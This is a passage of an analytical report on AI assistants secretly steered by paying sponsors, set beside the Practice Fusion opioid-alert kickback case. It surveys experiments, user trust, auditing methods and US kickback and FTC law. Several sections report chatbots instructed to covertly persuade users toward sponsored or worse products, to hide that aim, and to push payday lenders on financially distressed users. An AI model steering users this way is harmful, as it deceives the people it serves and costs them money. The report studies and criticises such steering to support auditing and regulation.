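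Effects vary widely even among good trials. In Mehta and colleagues' hepatitis C trial, testing rose by 38 points, five times the change that Bachhuber and colleagues found. The change in Bachhuber and colleagues' trial may have been smaller because many doctors have firm views on how many tablets a patient needs.

### Experiments with AI assistants

The newest experiment with a chatbot, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), found that neither ChatGPT's advice nor another person's changed how people split a prize with charity. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of it they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers. The researchers promised that there was no deception, so the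 experiment did not test a hidden sponsor, but it shows that talking to a chatbot does not change every decision.

A chatbot promoting a product did much better in an experiment on savings plans. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked participants to choose between two index funds, with real money depending on the result. The funds followed the same fictional index but charged different fees, and one was always better for the amount the participant had decided to invest.

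Suppose fund A charges $1 on each purchase and 4% of the final value, while fund B charges $3 and 1%. Before any growth, a $100 purchase leaves $99 × 0.96 = $95.04 in A and $97 × 0.99 = $96.03 in B. Growth multiplies both amounts equally, so B leaves more whatever the market does. With a $50 purchase, A leaves more, $47.04 against $46.53. Most people can't tell at a glance which fund is better, so an adviser can help or mislead them.

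When the chatbot promoted the better fund, the share of people choosing that fund rose by 23.6 percentage points compared with no advice. When it promoted the worse fund, the share choosing the better one fell by 29.3 points. Human advisers, who were ordinary participants earning a commission, also influenced choices, but less. When both promoted the worse fund, a chatbot presented as the bank's own reduced the share choosing the better fund by 13.6 points more than these advisers did. Professional financial advisers had more influence than the ordinary participants, but still less than the chatbot.

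This experiment measures harm unusually well, because anyone who followed the bad advice was certain to end up with less money. Most sponsored recommendations are harder to judge because a buyer may like the sponsored product.

### Choosing an e-book

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on whether people notice. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, expecting to receive the one they chose. A random fifth of the books had been secretly labelled as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time. The study used five AI models as the shopping assistant, and the results were similar across them.

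| How the sponsored books were promoted | Participants who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Listed first in ordinary search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Listed first by a chatbot, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of sponsored books among those a participant named as promoted. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. Only 22.3% of participants reported any bias when the chatbot was openly persuasive, and 14.6% did when it hid its aim.

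For a silent change, the most useful comparison is between the second and last rows. Hidden persuasion raised sponsored choices by 13.8 points over just listing the sponsored books first. When the chatbot only listed them first, its results did not differ significantly from those of ordinary search. Sponsored choices were about 20 points lower when the chatbot hid its aim than when it did not, so a partner who wants unnoticed influence may have to accept less of it.

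The persuasion seems to have worked largely by making the other books sound dull. The openly persuasive chatbot wrote an average of 67 more words about sponsored books and attached more caveats to their rivals. Caveats and flat descriptions of the rivals predicted a sponsored choice better than praise did. The researchers did not assign these tactics at random, so this is a correlation, but it suggests that a reviewer who looks only for exaggerated praise will miss much of the influence.

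Afterwards, Salvi and colleagues let participants swap their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the conditions. The researchers take this as a sign that persuasion produced real conviction. But the books cost $7.40 on average, and most people in every group preferred a dollar, so the chatbot had changed a choice that many of them barely valued. It might have had less success with a choice of hospital, which the experiment didn't test.

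Tang and Shin also tested whether people notice ads in a chatbot's answers. They gave 179 people everyday online tasks and a chatbot with no ads, undisclosed ads or labelled ads. The participants did not know the experiment was about advertising. Tang and Shin concluded that people probably would not notice undisclosed ads.

### Shopping with real money

Zac and Gal gave 265 people €15 each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep the change. One group used ordinary online search. The others had help from ChatGPT, Gemini, or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive products. People who used that version spent over €1 more on average than people who used search, and the clothes they bought had no better ratings. According to Zac and Gal, users did not detect the manipulation, although those with an AI assistant trusted it less than the search group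 trusted search.

Steering explains only part of the euro, because people using the ordinary chatbots also spent more than people using search. Zac and Gal attribute this partly to the chatbots' bias toward well-known brands. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that, even without a sponsor, customers were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original. An auditor who used ordinary search as the baseline would therefore blame the partner for effects that any chatbot has.

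### Hypothetical choices and stated beliefs

Some experiments measure what people say they would do or believe. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), researchers gave participants imaginary situations, including purchases and emotional dilemmas. Each situation had one best option and three that were harmful to varying degrees. The assistant had a hidden incentive to promote one of the harmful options. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants moved towards the harmful choices, and that a hidden incentive alone worked nearly as well as explicit psychological tactics. A deployer could therefore apparently get most of the effect by giving the model a goal in the system prompt, without telling it how to persuade people.

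In their own experiment, Shen and colleagues had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain talk with GPT-4o about a practical question, such as whether to start investing. Some conversations had a hidden aim, either harmful or benign. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

The most useful finding for an auditor is that when the researchers applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation to the transcripts, the scores did not track how far people's beliefs moved. AI models predicted the change directly only moderately well, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5. A bland transcript may therefore have changed more minds than one full of sales tactics. Auditors can establish that an assistant is biased by reading its answers, but they have to measure the size of the effect from what people did next.

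### What carries over between the two fields

The table lists the main results that involve real choices. The book and fund experiments took place in artificial settings, but participants expected their choices to affect what they received.

| Study | Decision | Compared with | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Zhou | Prescribing long-acting opioids | The trend among similar doctors | 5.9% more prescriptions |
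| Bachhuber and colleagues | Number of opioid tablets | Sites with the old presets | 7.6 points more prescriptions for 10 or fewer |
| *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* | Sharing a possible prize | No advice | No change |
| Greubel and colleagues | Choosing a fund | No advice | 29.3 points fewer good choices |
| Salvi and colleagues | Choosing a book | Sponsored books listed first, in neutral words | 13.8 points more sponsored choices when the chatbot hid its aim |
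| Zac and Gal | Buying clothes | Online search | Over €1 more spent out of €15 |

The alerts raised long-acting opioids' share of the sampled doctors' prescriptions by 0.02 percentage points, or about 9%, while the secretive chatbot raised sponsored book choices by 13.8 points, or about 52%. The chatbot's effect was therefore almost 700 times as large in percentage points, but only roughly six times as large in relative terms. The percentage-point comparison exaggerates the difference because long-acting opioids made up only about 0.2% of the doctors' prescriptions of all kinds.

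Even the factor of six shouldn't be taken as a general rule. Every participant in the book experiment had to choose a book, but most patients who triggered an alert did not need an opioid. The alerts also ran for years, while the chatbot had one session. Clinicians and ordinary users may also respond differently to the same advice. The evidence in both fields supports the more limited conclusion that a change can shift real decisions without most of the people affected realising it.

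### Working out the effect of a particular change

For an AI assistant, the effect of a changed default depends on how much more often the assistant recommends the partner and how often people act on the extra recommendations. Tests without human users measure only the first. In *Just Ask for a Table*, ten open models given a mild sponsorship instruction recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, but the test did not include travellers who could accept or refuse it.

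Suppose a travel assistant answers a million hotel questions a month, and a paid instruction raises one chain's share of recommendations from 20% to 25%. If 4% of the 50,000 added recommendations lead to a booking that the user would not otherwise have made with the chain, it gains 2,000 bookings a month, or 500 if the rate is 1%. The estimate depends heavily on this rate, which an outsider can only guess, and the rates from the book experiment can't be used in its place.

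The deployer can measure how far the instruction moves decisions by leaving it out for a random tenth of users and comparing how often each group books the chain. Practice Fusion never ran such a trial on its alerts. Software companies often release changes to some users first, so the comparison may already exist, and an auditor should ask for it by name, as an A/B test or holdout group. The auditor should also ask for data on bookings made after the deployer withdrew the instruction. If Li and Zhou are right about habit, much of the effect of the opioid alerts came after Practice Fusion had switched them off.

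## How a user's position differs from a clinician's

Li and Zhou studied doctors treating patients, while most people in the experiments with AI assistants were choosing something for themselves. Some differences between the two positions make a paid change to an assistant more serious than the opioid alerts, because the user is easier to influence or the influence is harder to trace, and other differences make it less serious.

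### Training and the ability to check advice

A doctor looking at Practice Fusion's menu had medical training and could compare the menu with the CDC guideline. Someone who asks an assistant which painkiller to take usually has neither the training nor the guideline. In AP-NORC's poll *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), only 20% of American adults said it was easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate. People defer more to automated advice when it is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. The user's lack of training therefore makes the AI case more serious, though perhaps by less than one would expect, since doctors also follow bad advice from machines.

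In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked 223 physicians to treat imaginary patients who had an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified each patient as highly or only slightly sensitive to the drug, but the labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. Although the physicians saw each result straight away, they gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct rating for both was 50.

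In the second experiment, the drug had no effect. Patients recovered 70% of the time with or without it, so the correct rating was zero, but the physicians gave ratings of 67.6 and 47.2. Ordinary internet users had made the same mistakes in an earlier version of the task.

Because the disease was invented, the physicians had no relevant knowledge to draw on. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that trusting the system may be reasonable in that position. The experiments suggest that medical training gives little protection outside what a doctor already knows, but they don't suggest that a pain specialist would be as easily misled about opioids.

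Experience with a decision does help people resist wrong advice about it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers had made the first ten suggestions correct so that the radiologists would trust the system. An assistant that favours a sponsor in only a few of its answers could build trust in the same way.

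Training in AI use does not remove the problem either. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course. They could consult ChatGPT on six fictitious cases, and about 70% did. Physicians whose version contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

A doctor who agrees with a wrong suggestion may have reached the same conclusion independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes 260 consultations that 13 Spanish family doctors held with simulated patients. When the AI's diagnosis was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same diagnosis in 55.8% of cases, and doctors who could not see it did so in 38.8%. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant. The assistant also raised the doctors'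 overall accuracy from 62.3% to 74.6%, so they had good reason to pay attention to it. One of the study's authors works for the company that makes the assistant.

Evidence also suggests that doctors resist algorithmic advice. Medical Economics reports that people often distrust and override it, and that this tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. In a trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a statistical test could barely distinguish the notes of doctors whose patients had used the chatbot from other doctors' notes. The researchers take this as compelling evidence that the doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's assessments. However, such a test would probably miss a commercial bias as small as the one the opioid alerts produced.

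### Professional duty and who bears the harm

A doctor may have to justify a prescription to the patient, a medical board or a court. The label of Purdue's leading drug relied on this professional check. A person booking a hotel through an AI assistant has no such duty, and nobody else is responsible for checking the assistant's advice. The AI case is more serious in that respect, but it is less serious in another, because patients expect a loyalty from doctors that few people expect from a travel site.

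The AI case is also less serious because the person who sees the recommendation is usually the one harmed if it is wrong. In the opioid case, the doctor saw the alert and the patient took the drug. The patient could not question a suggestion they never saw, and the doctor did not risk addiction by accepting it. An assistant's user normally has both a reason to check the recommendation and a chance to object. This does not hold when people ask on someone else's behalf, for example when choosing a care home for a parent.

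### One answer instead of a menu

The treatment menu showed doctors opioids in the same list as other treatments (nine entries in the facts that Practice Fusion accepted, ten in the U.S. Department of Justice's charge). An assistant may recommend one option and leave out the rest. The user can ask for alternatives, but may not know that any exist. This makes a paid change to an assistant more serious, because the sponsor can benefit from what the assistant omits as well as from what it recommends.

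Doctors also habitually ignored alerts, which gave their patients some protection. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alarms can make overriding alerts automatic. The table gives rates from three other sources. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites a study of drug-interaction alerts in different health systems. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* covers 1,243 alerts about treating high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about how patients' genes affect their response to common painkillers.

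| Alert | Share that clinicians overrode |
|---|---|
| Drug interactions | 49% to 96%, median 87% |
| Blood pressure in kidney disease | 59.6% |
| Painkillers and genes, all specialties | 37% |
| Painkillers and genes, family and internal medicine | 52% |
| Painkillers and genes, pain medicine | 44% |
| Painkillers and genes, orthopaedics | 31% |
| Painkillers and genes, emergency medicine | 4% |

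The blood pressure alert is the closest match to the Pain CDS because it prompted primary care doctors to treat a condition. Interaction alerts usually warn against a drug the doctor has already chosen. Clinicians postponed another 14.6% of the blood pressure alerts until the next visit. If they treated the opioid alerts similarly, they were habitually setting aside most of the sponsor's messages.

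Overall override rates can hide large differences between specialties. Emergency clinicians overrode only 3 of their 75 painkiller alerts, and emergency medicine was also among the specialties where Practice Fusion reported the biggest shift towards extended-release opioids. This overlap may be a coincidence, since there were so few alerts and they were on a different subject. Auditors still have reason to ask for override rates by specialty instead of a single average.

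Doctors often ignore alerts because so many are useless. At one medical centre, clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later review classified 92% of them as clinically insignificant. Users have less reason to develop this habit with an assistant because they asked for the answer. They might learn to ignore an assistant that kept interrupting them with offers, but a sponsor who pays for a place in a requested answer avoids that problem.

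### Questioning the adviser

An AI assistant's user can ask why it made a recommendation and what it left out, whereas a doctor could not question the opioid alert. This makes the AI case less serious for people who know what to ask. In *Just Ask for a Table*, asking for a neutral comparison table and then the cheapest acceptable flight cut the open models' rate of sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0%. Telling the model to disregard any instruction to favour sponsors cut the rate to 3.7%, and asking it to act as an independent travel adviser cut it only to 20.1%.

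These questions worked in a test where the model had a list of both flights and their prices. On a real travel site, the deployer's search might not retrieve the cheaper flight, and a comparison table would then leave it out. A user who suspects nothing also has no particular reason to ask for a table.

### Personal tailoring

The Pain CDS used pain scores and diagnoses to decide when to appear, then showed everyone the same menu. An assistant can vary both the product and the argument for it from user to user. *Just Ask for a Table* also tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, which recommended the expensive sponsored flight to 10% to 15% of users with $500 and 88% to 93% of users with $200,000. The site's commission made little difference. Rarely recommending the flight to people who can't afford it could be sensible, but the model still steered richer users to the sponsor's product much more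 often.

Poorer users did not receive the same consideration when the sponsor was a payday lender. When instructed to promote such lenders, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o did so in all 200 tests with a user in financial distress. Neither model is current, so the results don't indicate what today's assistants would do, but they show how a sponsor could reach people when an offer is most likely to hurt them.

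Assistants often have the information for this sort of targeting. In a poll by the health research organisation KFF (2026), 41% of people who had used AI for health information had uploaded personal medical details such as test results or doctors' notes. Tailoring makes the AI case more serious, and an auditor's conversation may be very different from the one that misled somebody else.

### The trail left behind

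Pharmacies and insurers keep their own records of prescriptions, so Li and Zhou could study the opioid alerts years later using Medicare data that neither Practice Fusion nor Purdue controlled. No comparable records cover the hotels, insurance policies and supplements that people buy after talking to an assistant, because the conversations are private and the purchases are scattered among thousands of sellers.

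Salvi and colleagues point out that these systems are difficult to audit without access to their objectives, constraints and logs. This makes the AI case more serious for outside researchers. But a regulator who can demand the logs may have better evidence than the prosecutors in the opioid case had, because a saved conversation contains the exact words the user read and often the user's reply.

### How much people trust assistants

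Polls about AI in general make the public seem too suspicious to be misled. AP-NORC found that only 9% of American adults were extremely or very confident that information from AI is reliable. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 59% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Gallup (2026) reports that 27% trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025.

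People who use assistants for a particular purpose trust them much more. KFF found that 69% of those who had asked AI about their physical health trusted it a great deal or a fair amount to provide reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who had not. Some of that gap must exist because people who distrust AI don't ask it about their health. The relevant opinion for an auditor is that of the people who do ask, since a paid change can't influence those who don't.

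Evidence on whether users can recognise bad medical advice is mixed. In *But it sounded confident*, participants trusted inaccurate chatbot advice substantially less than accurate advice. But *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* cites an MIT study in which patients often trusted AI's medical advice more than that of human clinicians, even when the AI was wrong. Spotting errors would not be enough, because a sponsored answer can be accurate and still leave out a cheaper product that works equally well.

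### Do users have less protection than doctors?

On a pessimistic reading of the opioid case, trained professionals with a duty to check were a poor safeguard, so ordinary users have even less protection. A more reassuring reading is that users expect companies to sell them things, can switch to another assistant, and usually have less to lose than a patient on opioids.

Doctors did not expose the scheme, as the pessimists point out, but this does not show that most of them did what the sponsor wanted. Li and Zhou found only a small effect, which disappeared among doctors who already prescribed a few of these drugs. Like the mammogram experiment, this suggests that familiarity with the decision protects people. Most users lack that familiarity when they choose a mortgage or a drug, although a frequent traveller may know more about hotels than they could learn from the assistant.

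Vinas and colleagues' work supports a weaker version of the pessimistic argument. The physicians in their study did about as badly as the internet users, so on an unfamiliar question a user may be no worse protected than a doctor, though neither has much protection.

The claim that consumers expect selling has some support. In an Ipsos survey reported in EMARKETER's *Most consumers say ads would undermine the trust they're placing in AI*, 63% of American adults said that ads would make them trust AI search results less. But people who expect a sales pitch can still be swayed by it. Salvi and colleagues warned one group that the chatbot would promote certain books and labelled those books as sponsored. In that group, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, not significantly fewer than among people who received no warning. The shoppers in Zac and Gal's study were also less trusting, yet they did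 not notice that they were being steered.

Chatbot users can switch assistants much more easily than Practice Fusion's doctors could switch software. Pew Research Center found that 49% of American adults use chatbots. The shares using each of the seven chatbots in the survey add up to 116%, an average of more than two chatbots per user. Someone who already has a second assistant can get another opinion in a minute. But users have to notice a silent change before they can leave because of it, and a second assistant may favor the same famous brand for other reasons.

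The argument about lower stakes holds for e-books and most hotel rooms, but not for medical questions. Pew Research Center found that 20% of adults use chatbots for medical advice. KFF found that 19% had used AI in the past year to understand or compare treatments for physical health. Of those who asked AI about their physical health, 42% did not follow up with a doctor or other health professional.

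On the evidence so far, people probably won't notice a paid change, though most single purchases it influences will do little harm. An auditor should therefore give little weight to a deployer's claim that users can judge for themselves, and should assess the stakes from the questions people actually ask, since a general assistant may be asked about both sauce and chemotherapy.

### One allergy tablet and four decisions

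Many situations fall between a doctor seeing an alert and a shopper using a chatbot. Suppose the maker of a branded hay fever tablet pays deployers to have their assistants recommend it. A month's supply costs $24, while a generic with the same active ingredient and dose costs $9.

A family doctor asks a clinical assistant which antihistamine would suit a patient who drives for a living. The assistant chooses a suitable ingredient and gives the brand name. The doctor confirms that the ingredient is right and recommends the brand. The patient now pays $15 a month more than necessary because of a conversation they never saw. If the doctor recommends the brand to 50 such patients, together they pay an extra $750 a month. Of the four situations, this is the closest to the opioid case, though the harm is far smaller.

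The doctor would probably deny being influenced. Most of the trainee family doctors interviewed in Germany for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* said they remained responsible for clinical decisions, but three described a case in which they had been at risk of being strongly influenced by an AI's output. The interviews did not measure what the trainees prescribed. However, the surgeons who unknowingly followed a new preset for opioid doses show that a doctor can make the final decision and still be wrong about what shaped it.

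A patient might instead ask a general assistant about hay fever and buy the tablets directly. This case is less serious than the doctor's because the patient pays for the tablets and can ask whether a cheaper version exists. But there is also no doctor involved who might object. *Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases* reports that 78% of the 115 people surveyed had not discussed AI-generated information with a health professional. If the drug needed a prescription, a doctor would have to approve it, but the patient might ask for the brand by name. The doctor would see a patient's preference, with no sign that a drug maker had paid to influence it.

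An office manager might get the same recommendation when ordering tablets for the company's first-aid cupboard. Pew Research Center found that 38% of employed adults use chatbots for tasks at work. Twenty packets would cost the company an extra $300, but the office manager would lose nothing. The manager did not choose the assistant and can't switch to another one. The company may still have some protection, such as a purchasing department that compares prices and enough business to make the deployer answer its questions.

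Finally, someone might tell a personal agent, such as one of OpenAI's Dots, to keep the house stocked with hay fever tablets. Fortune (2026) reports that an arrangement between OpenAI and Visa will let people link their cards to ChatGPT and make it easier for merchants to accept orders from agents. An earlier OpenAI service, Instant Checkout, closed in March 2026 after errors and little interest from merchants, who had to pay OpenAI a fee.

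How much a person reviews depends on the permissions. OpenAI told Sherwood News that it had trained an earlier agent to ask explicitly before making online purchases. According to an OpenAI help page, an approval card may appear before an action in a connected app. Depending on the action and the account, the user can approve it once, also allow future low-risk actions, or choose "Always allow". The review in ChatGPT Wallet would show a $24 packet of tablets, but not necessarily the $9 packet that the agent did not choose. If the user had given a standing approval that covered the order, nobody would review it, and the household would spend an extra $180 in a year.

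When an AI agent buys without review, it doesn't have to persuade anyone, because whatever it chooses gets ordered. If a payment raises a brand's share of the agent's choices from 20% to 25%, the brand's share of those orders rises by the same five points. An auditor can measure the whole effect by giving the agent money and a shopping list, then counting how often it buys the brand.

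## Deciding which law applies

American law treats the same kind of paid recommendation differently depending on whether it goes to a doctor, a patient or a traveller, largely because of who pays for the product. Practice Fusion and Purdue faced kickback charges because federal health programmes could be billed for the opioids. Those programmes do not pay for hotel rooms, so a lawyer assessing a travel assistant has to start with other laws.

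### What the opioid case settled

Prosecutors charged Practice Fusion with two federal crimes: conspiring with Purdue to take kickbacks, and soliciting and receiving them. The second is an offence under the Anti-Kickback Statute, which bans paying or accepting rewards for business that federal health programmes may fund.

The US Department of Justice agreed to defer its prosecution of Practice Fusion for three years from January 27, 2020. It could extend the deferral by up to two years if the company broke the agreement, so the term ended by January 2025 at the latest. If the company complied, prosecutors had to ask the court within 30 days of the term's end to dismiss the charges. The agreement did not protect any individual employee.

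The $145 million had three parts:

| Part | Amount | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal fine | $25,398,300 | The opioid alerts |
| Forfeiture | $959,700 | The opioid alerts; the same sum that Purdue had agreed to pay |
| Civil payments | $118,642,000 | Fourteen sponsored arrangements and certification failures, both alleged |

Of the $145 million, about $26.4 million was criminal penalties for the opioid alerts. The rest, more than four-fifths, was civil, and much of the civil case had nothing to do with opioids, so the $145 million total overstates the penalty for the alerts.

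The civil case relied on the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from anyone who causes others to bill it falsely. Practice Fusion did not bill Medicare for drugs. The government's theory was that sponsors paid for alerts, doctors prescribed the sponsors' drugs, and the kickbacks made the resulting bills false. The Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* lists the fourteen arrangements, which run from November 11, 2013 to August 17, 2017. The opioid contract of March 1, 2016 is the ninth. The department alleged that some alerts promoted a specific product or class of products and did not always reflect accepted medical standards. In at least one case, Practice Fusion's lawyers had noted that the guidance was "not the gold standard".

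Practice Fusion did not admit the other thirteen arrangements, so an auditor should not cite them as proven kickbacks.

In the certification claims, the department alleged that Practice Fusion had falsely told its certifier that its software met the requirements. Doctors could receive federal incentive payments only if they used a certified EHR. Some versions of the software allegedly could not export all patients' records in a standard form and did not always use the required codes for diagnoses and laboratory tests. The settlement divides the money between the federal government and the states but gives no separate figure for these failures.

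Allscripts, a larger health-software company, bought Practice Fusion in February 2018, while the opioid alerts were running, and later guaranteed the civil payment. A company that plans to buy an AI deployer could become responsible for a similar payment, so it has reason to ask about sponsored changes before it signs.

Purdue pleaded guilty to three conspiracy charges on November 24, 2020. Two were for paying kickbacks to doctors, through a speaker programme, and to Practice Fusion. The third was for defrauding the United States and breaking the federal law on food and drugs. A federal court in Newark sentenced the company on April 28, 2026, according to the Department of Justice's *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Sentenced for Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies*. The court imposed a $3.544 billion fine, to be handled in Purdue's bankruptcy, and $2 billion in forfeiture. The department will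 credit up to $1.775 billion against the forfeiture for money that reaches state, local and tribal governments, if Purdue emerges from bankruptcy as a company run for public benefit. The penalties cover a decade of misconduct, including misleading the Drug Enforcement Administration, so they can't be used to estimate the penalty for a sponsored alert.

Neither case binds a court judging an AI assistant. Both companies settled the charges by agreement, so no judge had to decide a dispute over what counts as a kickback. Practice Fusion's agreement with prosecutors states that it "is not intended as precedent for other cases". Practice Fusion's case is still a useful analogy because it shows how prosecutors read the statute. They charged the company with using software to recommend drugs or arrange for their purchase, although it wrote no prescriptions and treated no patients. The same reading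 could cover the deployer of an AI assistant.

### The elements of a kickback

The charge against Practice Fusion contains four elements, and prosecutors have to prove all of them.

The first is payment, or "remuneration" in legal terms. It covers anything of value, so free data or a discount can count as well as cash. It also doesn't have to go to the doctor. Purdue paid the software company, and the doctors who saw the alerts received nothing from the deal.

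The second is knowledge. The company must have acted "knowingly and willfully", meaning roughly that it knew what it was doing and knew it was wrong. Since 2010, prosecutors have not had to show that the defendant knew about this particular statute. Several appeals courts have followed *United States v. Greber* (1985), which held that a payment can be a kickback if just one of its purposes was to generate federally funded business. Under that test, the research study in Purdue's contract would not have made the rest of the deal lawful.

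The third is recommending a purchase or arranging for one. This is the hardest element to apply to software, because almost any advertisement recommends something. In *United States v. Sorensen* (2025), a federal appeals court in Chicago overturned the conviction of a man who sold orthopaedic braces and paid marketing firms to find customers. The firms sent draft orders to the patients' doctors, who rejected most of them. The court treated the payments as advertising costs because the firms could not make the doctors' decisions or improperly influence them. The ruling binds only federal courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, but a deployer's lawyers would cite it elsewhere.

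The fourth is an item that a federal programme such as Medicare or Medicaid may pay for in whole or in part.

Federal safe harbour rules also protect some arrangements, including fair-market fees for genuine services under a written contract, as long as the fee does not depend on the volume or value of the federal business generated. A price calculated from expected prescriptions, as Practice Fusion's was, would probably not qualify.

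### Three invented deployers

Suppose a company offers doctors a free clinical assistant. The maker of a blood-pressure drug pays the company $500,000 a year to add a line to the system prompt telling the assistant to name that drug first whenever a doctor asks about hypertension. Medicare covers the drug. The case involves payment, recommendation and federal funding, so it would probably depend on what the company's staff knew and intended. *Sorensen* would be a weak defence because the marketing firms in that case sent requests that doctors could recognise and refuse, whereas this assistant answers the doctor's own question while appearing neutral.

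A "sponsored" label would not necessarily protect the company, because the Anti-Kickback Statute prohibits the payment itself, whether or not the doctor knows about it. The label would make the arrangement look less like a scheme to deceive, which could help the company dispute intent, but it is not a general defence.

The second company runs an assistant for patients. A drug maker pays the company $40 each time a user fills a first prescription for a diabetes drug that Medicare covers. The assistant suggests the drug, then offers to book a video appointment with a doctor who can prescribe it. The booking looks like arranging a purchase, and a fee for each prescription is strong evidence of purpose. The company would have a better argument under *Sorensen* than the first company would, because an independent doctor still has to agree. That argument would weaken if the assistant sent patients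 only to doctors who nearly always prescribed the drug.

Excluding Medicare and Medicaid patients from the programme would help the company's case, but health regulators have long been suspicious of such exclusions because a payment for private patients can also influence the treatment of federally insured ones. A case over the branded hay fever tablet from the earlier example would be harder to prosecute because Medicare's drug benefit generally does not cover medicines sold without a prescription. Medicaid does pay for some of these when a doctor prescribes them.

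The third company runs a travel assistant. A hotel chain pays the company $500,000 a year to have the assistant name the chain first whenever a room is available, and tells the company in writing to keep the deal secret.

| Element | Clinician's assistant | Patient's assistant | Travel assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Knowledge | Depends on the records | Likely, given a fee per prescription | Yes |
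| Recommending or arranging | Yes, though contestable as advertising | Likely, if it also books the doctor | Yes |
| Federally funded item | Yes | Yes | No |

The travel company has been at least as secretive as Practice Fusion was, and the written instruction would make its knowledge easy to prove. But it has not committed this offence, because no federal health programme pays for the room.

### Paid recommendations as deception

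The most useful American law for the travel assistant is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, enforces it. Under the FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* (2016), a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning it would probably affect their choices.

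The policy draws on cases much older than AI assistants. In the 1960s, the FTC considered a newspaper column that advertised local restaurants. Each write-up described how the kitchen prepared a meal, named the chef or head waiter, and gave the prices. The FTC decided that the column looked like an independent opinion and needed a clear label. A travel assistant's recommendation looks like an independent opinion in much the same way.

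The FTC's position on search engines is an even closer match. The FTC says that people expect a search engine to rank results by relevance, using impartial criteria, and that taking money for a higher place without clearly disclosing it is deceptive. The hotel may really be quiet and close to the station, but under the policy, accurate claims do not excuse a misleading format. The FTC's definition of product claims also includes claims about a whole category, so leaving out the brand name, as Purdue did, would not by itself exempt a message from the policy.

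A disclosure has to appear with the recommendation, in simple words. If the travel company mentioned the payment only on the booking page, after the user had clicked, the disclosure would come too late to correct the first impression.

In 2020 the FTC settled with LendEDU, a website that ranked student loans and other financial products, over allegations that the site sold higher positions while calling its rankings objective. LendEDU paid $350,000. Nearly the same legal theory would apply to a company that sold placement in its chatbot's answers while calling them objective.

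The travel company's lawyers could argue that the payment was not material, though I don't expect this to succeed. They could cite Salvi and colleagues' experiment with e-books, in which people chose sponsored books about as often when the chatbot's promotions carried labels and a warning as when they didn't. If disclosure doesn't change what people buy, the lawyers could say, then perhaps its absence deceived nobody in a way that matters.

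The FTC's test also covers how people treat the message, such as whether they give it more credence than they would an advertisement. One experiment with cheap books provides little evidence about hotels.

Section 5 has practical limits. A policy statement describes how the FTC reads the law, and the agency would still have to prove its case. Consumers can't sue under Section 5, but every state has its own law against deceptive practices, many of which allow private suits. A 2021 Supreme Court ruling also made it harder for the FTC to recover consumers' money, so a first offence may cost a company less than it earned from the offence.

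### The FTC's proposal and other moves in 2026

On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed a policy on AI companies that secretly steer their systems' answers. The FTC's announcement (2026) refers to "undisclosed ideological objectives" and does not mention payment, but the proposal itself seems broader. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) summarises it as covering "ideological or other objectives" that conflict with users' expectations of accuracy and objectivity. That wording would easily cover steering paid for by a hotel chain. The proposal would not generally cover ordinary model errors, and a company could not rely on a disclosure buried in its terms of service.

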